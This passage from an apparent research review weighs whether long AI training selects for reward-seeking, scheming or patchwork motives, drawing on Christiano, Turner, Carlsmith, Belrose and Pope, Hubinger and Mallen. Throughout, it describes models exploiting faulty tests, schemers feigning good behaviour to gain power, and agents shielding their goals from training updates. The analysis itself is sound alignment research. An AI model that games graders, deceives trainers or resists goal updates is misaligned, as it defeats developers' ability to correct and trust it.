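The step from a compact procedure to search is weak. Hubinger and colleagues note that simple rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, and a limit on computing time favours ready-made heuristics over search. Gradient descent also has to reach a search procedure through small improvements, and a partly formed one may be useless. The addition network follows a fixed formula and compares no plans. The transformers that matched ridge regression come a little closer to search, since ridge regression finds the weights that minimize a penalized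 error, but a formula can also give those weights. Much of what the CoinRun agents did may have been habit. Diversity clearly produced general skills in these cases, but there is much less evidence that it produced search.

### Selection for pursuing reward

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argues that long training favours models that think about reward. A model that understands its situation well can get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. If two coding tasks in a hundred have faulty tests that only a wrong program passes, a model that always writes correct programs scores 98, and one that works out what the tests accept scores 100. Christiano grants that this outcome isn't guaranteed, since gradient descent can miss the better policy, but he thinks a model's lower loss is a strong reason to expect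 training to produce it rather than another.

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training strengthens whatever computations led to a rewarded action. If an agent earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, these might include recognizing rubbish and reaching for it, and they need not involve any thought about reward. Training also selects for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

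Turner adds that evolution selected people for leaving descendants without making this their main aim. Christiano finds the comparison weak because human brains do many things besides learning from reward, and because people do want thriving grandchildren. He expects further selection would strengthen this desire.

The disagreement is about whether the behaviour that earns the most reward ever differs from doing the task during training. If it never does, a model that pursues reward earns nothing extra by doing so, and no number of steps will favour it for that reason. Christiano expects the two to differ in ordinary training because graders are imperfect. One could check whether this happens on a fixed list of tasks. The list has to contain a grading flaw, and the model has to produce the behaviour that exploits it.

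Exploration can fail even if training never ends. Turner points out that the convergence theorems assume the agent tries everything, and that a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself. A language model in a sandbox doesn't face this danger, but it may never find the right action. If an exploit requires 20 unusual tokens in a row, and each has a 1 per cent probability, the model will produce it on average once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. Most of the models in Countdown-Code learned to cheat only after seeing examples, or never learned at all.

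A more capable agent might deliberately avoid exploring. In Turner's example, training has made an agent seek raspberries, worth 1 point each. A maze contains a blueberry worth 100. The agent foresees that eating the blueberry would change its goal and lead it to gather fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze. A critic replied that an agent that could foresee the update could also foresee the 100 points, and would go in. The two sides assume different starting goals. The agent stays out if it already cares about raspberries and goes in if it already plans for reward. The example therefore shows that an agent could protect the goal it has, but not which goal it would acquire first.

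Turner also objects to claiming convergence "in the limit" without specifying what goes to infinity. One has to specify the mixture of data, whether the agent can alter its own training, and whether data or time goes to infinity first. That order can change the outcome. Suppose that one episode in 1,000 separates reward from the task. If developers draw 100 episodes and train on them forever, there is a 90 per cent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that none of them separates the two, in which case further training never will. If new episodes keep arriving, some are certain to separate them eventually. Unlimited steps on fixed data take time to infinity first, which is the less favourable order for Christiano's argument.

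Another reply uses a choice between two levers to show that Turner's claim has limits too. A simple network trained with the left lever always paying out learns to pull left. If the payout moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left until further training changes it. Suppose instead that the payout sometimes switches sides during training, and that the network can remember its past rewards. It can then learn to change levers in response to those rewards, even with its parameters frozen. If the good lever pays 80 per cent of the time and the bad one 20 per cent, each failure of the lever it has been pulling multiplies the odds that the payout has switched by four. Starting from odds of 1 to 1,000, five failures make a switch slightly more likely than not. This second network tracks reward although the training algorithm only reinforced its actions. Learning to do so required a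 source of reward that varied during training, which an environment where the left lever always pays does not provide.

Turner allows for something similar when he writes that training on a broad range of tasks may strengthen thinking about reward, because such thinking helps with every task while each task-specific skill helps with only one. The grader gap grew during o3's training, which is consistent with this and is the best evidence for Christiano's side, though that training run may not have repeated a fixed set of tasks.

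### Counting the ways to go wrong

A scheming model behaves well in training so that it can gain power later and use it for its own ends. In a report on scheming, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out a counting argument for expecting scheming. Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme, while a model that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. By this count, there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

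Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training problems perfectly. Only about 1 in 10^185,000,000 of these functions gets more than half of the other problems right. Judging by this count, a network would almost certainly fail to learn addition, but networks do learn it.

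Networks that fail to generalize are not hard to find, either. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers trained networks to do well on the training set and badly on other cases. These networks were close, in parameter space, to those found by ordinary training. Ordinary training reached 98.5 per cent accuracy on new cases, while the others stayed below 53 per cent, where guessing would give 50.

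They blame the principle of indifference, the rule of giving every possibility the same probability when nothing favours any of them. Under this rule, the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random from the whole circle.

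Evan Hubinger accepts that counting functions is a mistake, but thinks one should count algorithms or parameter settings instead, because a simple function can be implemented in far more ways than a complicated one. Suppose programs are 1,000 bits long, in a language that ignores any bits left over. A general rule takes 100 bits, whereas memorizing takes 500 bits for the training answers and 200 more for arbitrary answers elsewhere. There are 2²⁰⁰ memorizing functions and only one rule. But 2⁹⁰⁰ programs implement the rule, while each memorizing function has only 2³⁰⁰, or 2⁵⁰⁰ in all, so a count of programs correctly predicts that training will produce the rule.

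The same method can still favour schemers. Suppose a well-behaved model needs h bits of machinery plus g bits to specify the right goal. A schemer needs s bits of machinery, including whatever it takes to plan and deceive, but its goal can be whatever the leftover bits happen to encode. Schemers are then more numerous if s is less than h + g, meaning that the extra machinery for scheming takes fewer bits than specifying the right goal. Nobody has measured these quantities in a neural network. Hubinger says that researchers don't understand the space of parameters well enough to do the count for neural networks. Nora Belrose replies that the claim that most models would be schemers is then empirical and could easily be false.

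Researchers have so far measured parameter space to study memorization, but not scheming. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the size of the region of parameter space around a trained network in which networks behave similarly. The regions around overfitted networks were smaller, which supports Hubinger's account of why the parody fails. Belrose doesn't regard this as a return to indifference, because the relevant probabilities come from the distribution developers use to draw starting parameters.

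The size of a region of parameter space is a less reliable guide to what training will find when data are scarce. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compared gradient-based training with random sampling of binary networks. Across several architectures and datasets, the advantage of gradient-based training generally shrank as the training set grew. So with small fixed datasets, the training method matters more, beyond what a count of parameter settings would predict. Such a count also describes a single random draw, whereas unlimited training keeps changing the network. The digit networks, for example, stopped generalizing well long after they had fitted their data.

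Carlsmith replied to the parody with an analogy in which Bob goes out to eat in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing else, one would guess that he chose a Chinese restaurant. Suppose one then learns that Bob went golfing last week, although the town has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting would have wrongly predicted a trip to the cinema, but that is hardly a reason to drop the guess about his dinner. Similarly, it was reasonable to fear overfitting before anyone had evidence, and one can infer little about scheming from its absence until someone identifies what training prefers and shows that schemers lack it. If training prefers simplicity, it might even favor schemers, since their goals can be very simple. Carlsmith gives more weight to the extra reasoning that scheming requires.

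This reply preserves a modest version of the argument, in which the count is a reason to take scheming seriously but doesn't make it the likely outcome. A defender of the stronger version objected to *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of dividing up the possibilities. A response defending the paper gave an example from biology. Very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution repeatedly produces legs, so an outcome that is rare among the possibilities can still be the usual one if the selection process favours it.

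The number of distinct training cases matters differently for scheming than for overfitting. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels made agents much better at seeking it, even though countless odd goals were still consistent with every level. For an agent too simple to scheme, a few informative cases and a preference for simple goals seem to do much to instill the intended goal. A capable schemer would also behave well in those cases, so adding them would not rule out scheming. The counting argument therefore does not depend on repetition, but it does require a model that already understands training well enough to deceive its trainers, and none of the small networks in the earlier cases comes close to that understanding.

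### Different motives with the same score

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen (2025) treats these as competing outcomes that may all earn a perfect training score. The model describes an AI in terms of "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence what the AI does. Training strengthens a pattern if the behaviour it causes leads to that pattern being selected. Judging a motive therefore means working out what it would make the AI do, and whether that behaviour would increase the motive's influence on the AI that developers finally deploy.

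Three groups of motives rank highest. A fitness-seeker wants that influence for its own sake, or wants something that directly causes it, such as reward. A schemer wants it as a means to some later end. A kludge is a patchwork of narrower motives that together produce the best behaviour. If a coding model's reward is the number of tests passed plus a score for style, a model that wants to pass tests and to please the style grader, in the right proportions, will earn as much reward as one that wants reward itself.

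The groups behave differently outside training. Mallen describes "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or useless.

| Motive | Why it does well in training | Likely response to an honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Reward is what training selects for | Takes the reward |
| Influence after training | Reward leads to influence | Declines, to avoid removal |
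| A long-term goal (scheming) | Influence serves the goal | Declines if it sees the risk |
| Kludge | Each part fits some of the tasks | Depends on the parts |

Even motives within the same group can be impossible to tell apart during training. Mallen's sequel, *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, 2026), distinguishes a model that wants reward for the whole episode from one that cares only about the return on its current action. The two behave identically when a single reward arrives at the end of the episode, as is standard for language models.

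Mallen's main argument against kludges winning is that they cope badly with new situations. When a model has no suitable motive for a new task but knows what would earn reward, training strengthens the more general motives that use this knowledge. With a fixed set of tasks, that pressure disappears once the kludge earns full reward on all of them. Mallen thinks it quite plausible that real training has few enough kinds of incentive for this to happen, for example because developers reuse a handful of graders.

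Variety here means the number of different incentives, which may be much smaller than the number of tasks. Suppose a separate motive for each grader takes 50 bits to represent, and a general motive to find out and do what any grader rewards takes 400. The separate motives are shorter in total with up to seven graders and longer with nine or more, regardless of the number of tasks. These figures are invented, but the trade-off resembles the one between stored sums and the addition rule, which also had a critical size. The order of learning also matters. A general motive gets reinforced in every task from the start, so it may take over before the set of separate motives is complete, much as a model could learn to copy from the prompt before it memorized the labels.

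When different motives earn the same reward, which one training produces depends on what Mallen calls implicit priors, meaning everything besides reward that makes some motives more likely than others. Simplicity may favour one general motive over a patchwork of motives. Counting favours schemers over fitness-seekers, because many different long-term goals could lead a model to scheme. Speed favours kludges, because a ready-made habit needs no reasoning about reward or the distant future.

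A schemer needs to reason that it should seek influence only while this serves its real goal. Redwood Research suggests that if this reasoning never changes the model's behaviour in training, it might weaken and disappear, leaving a plain fitness-seeker. Something similar happened on a small scale in the transformers whose copying circuit faded under weight decay once stored answers had made it unnecessary. But if a circuit receives no gradient and no weight decay, it can remain unused indefinitely, as the irrelevant part of the starting weights does in linear regression without weight decay.

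Longer training weakens some of these priors but not others. Mallen expects the influence of pretraining to fade under enough selection, but not the tendency of unused reasoning to deteriorate. Both outcomes occur in linear models, where the starting point's influence on the answers fades under the logistic loss but persists under the squared loss.

The path that training takes can also affect which motives a model ends up with, and Mallen's model leaves this out. A model that is caught and penalized for an exploit early on may never try it again, even if a subtler version would earn more reward. Mallen doesn't expect real developers to train until behaviour is optimal, so motives that earn slightly less than the maximum, including the ones developers intend, could survive. Unlimited steps would remove most of the room for such motives wherever the model keeps trying alternatives, but where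 it has stopped, training can continue forever without selecting for a motive that would earn more reward.
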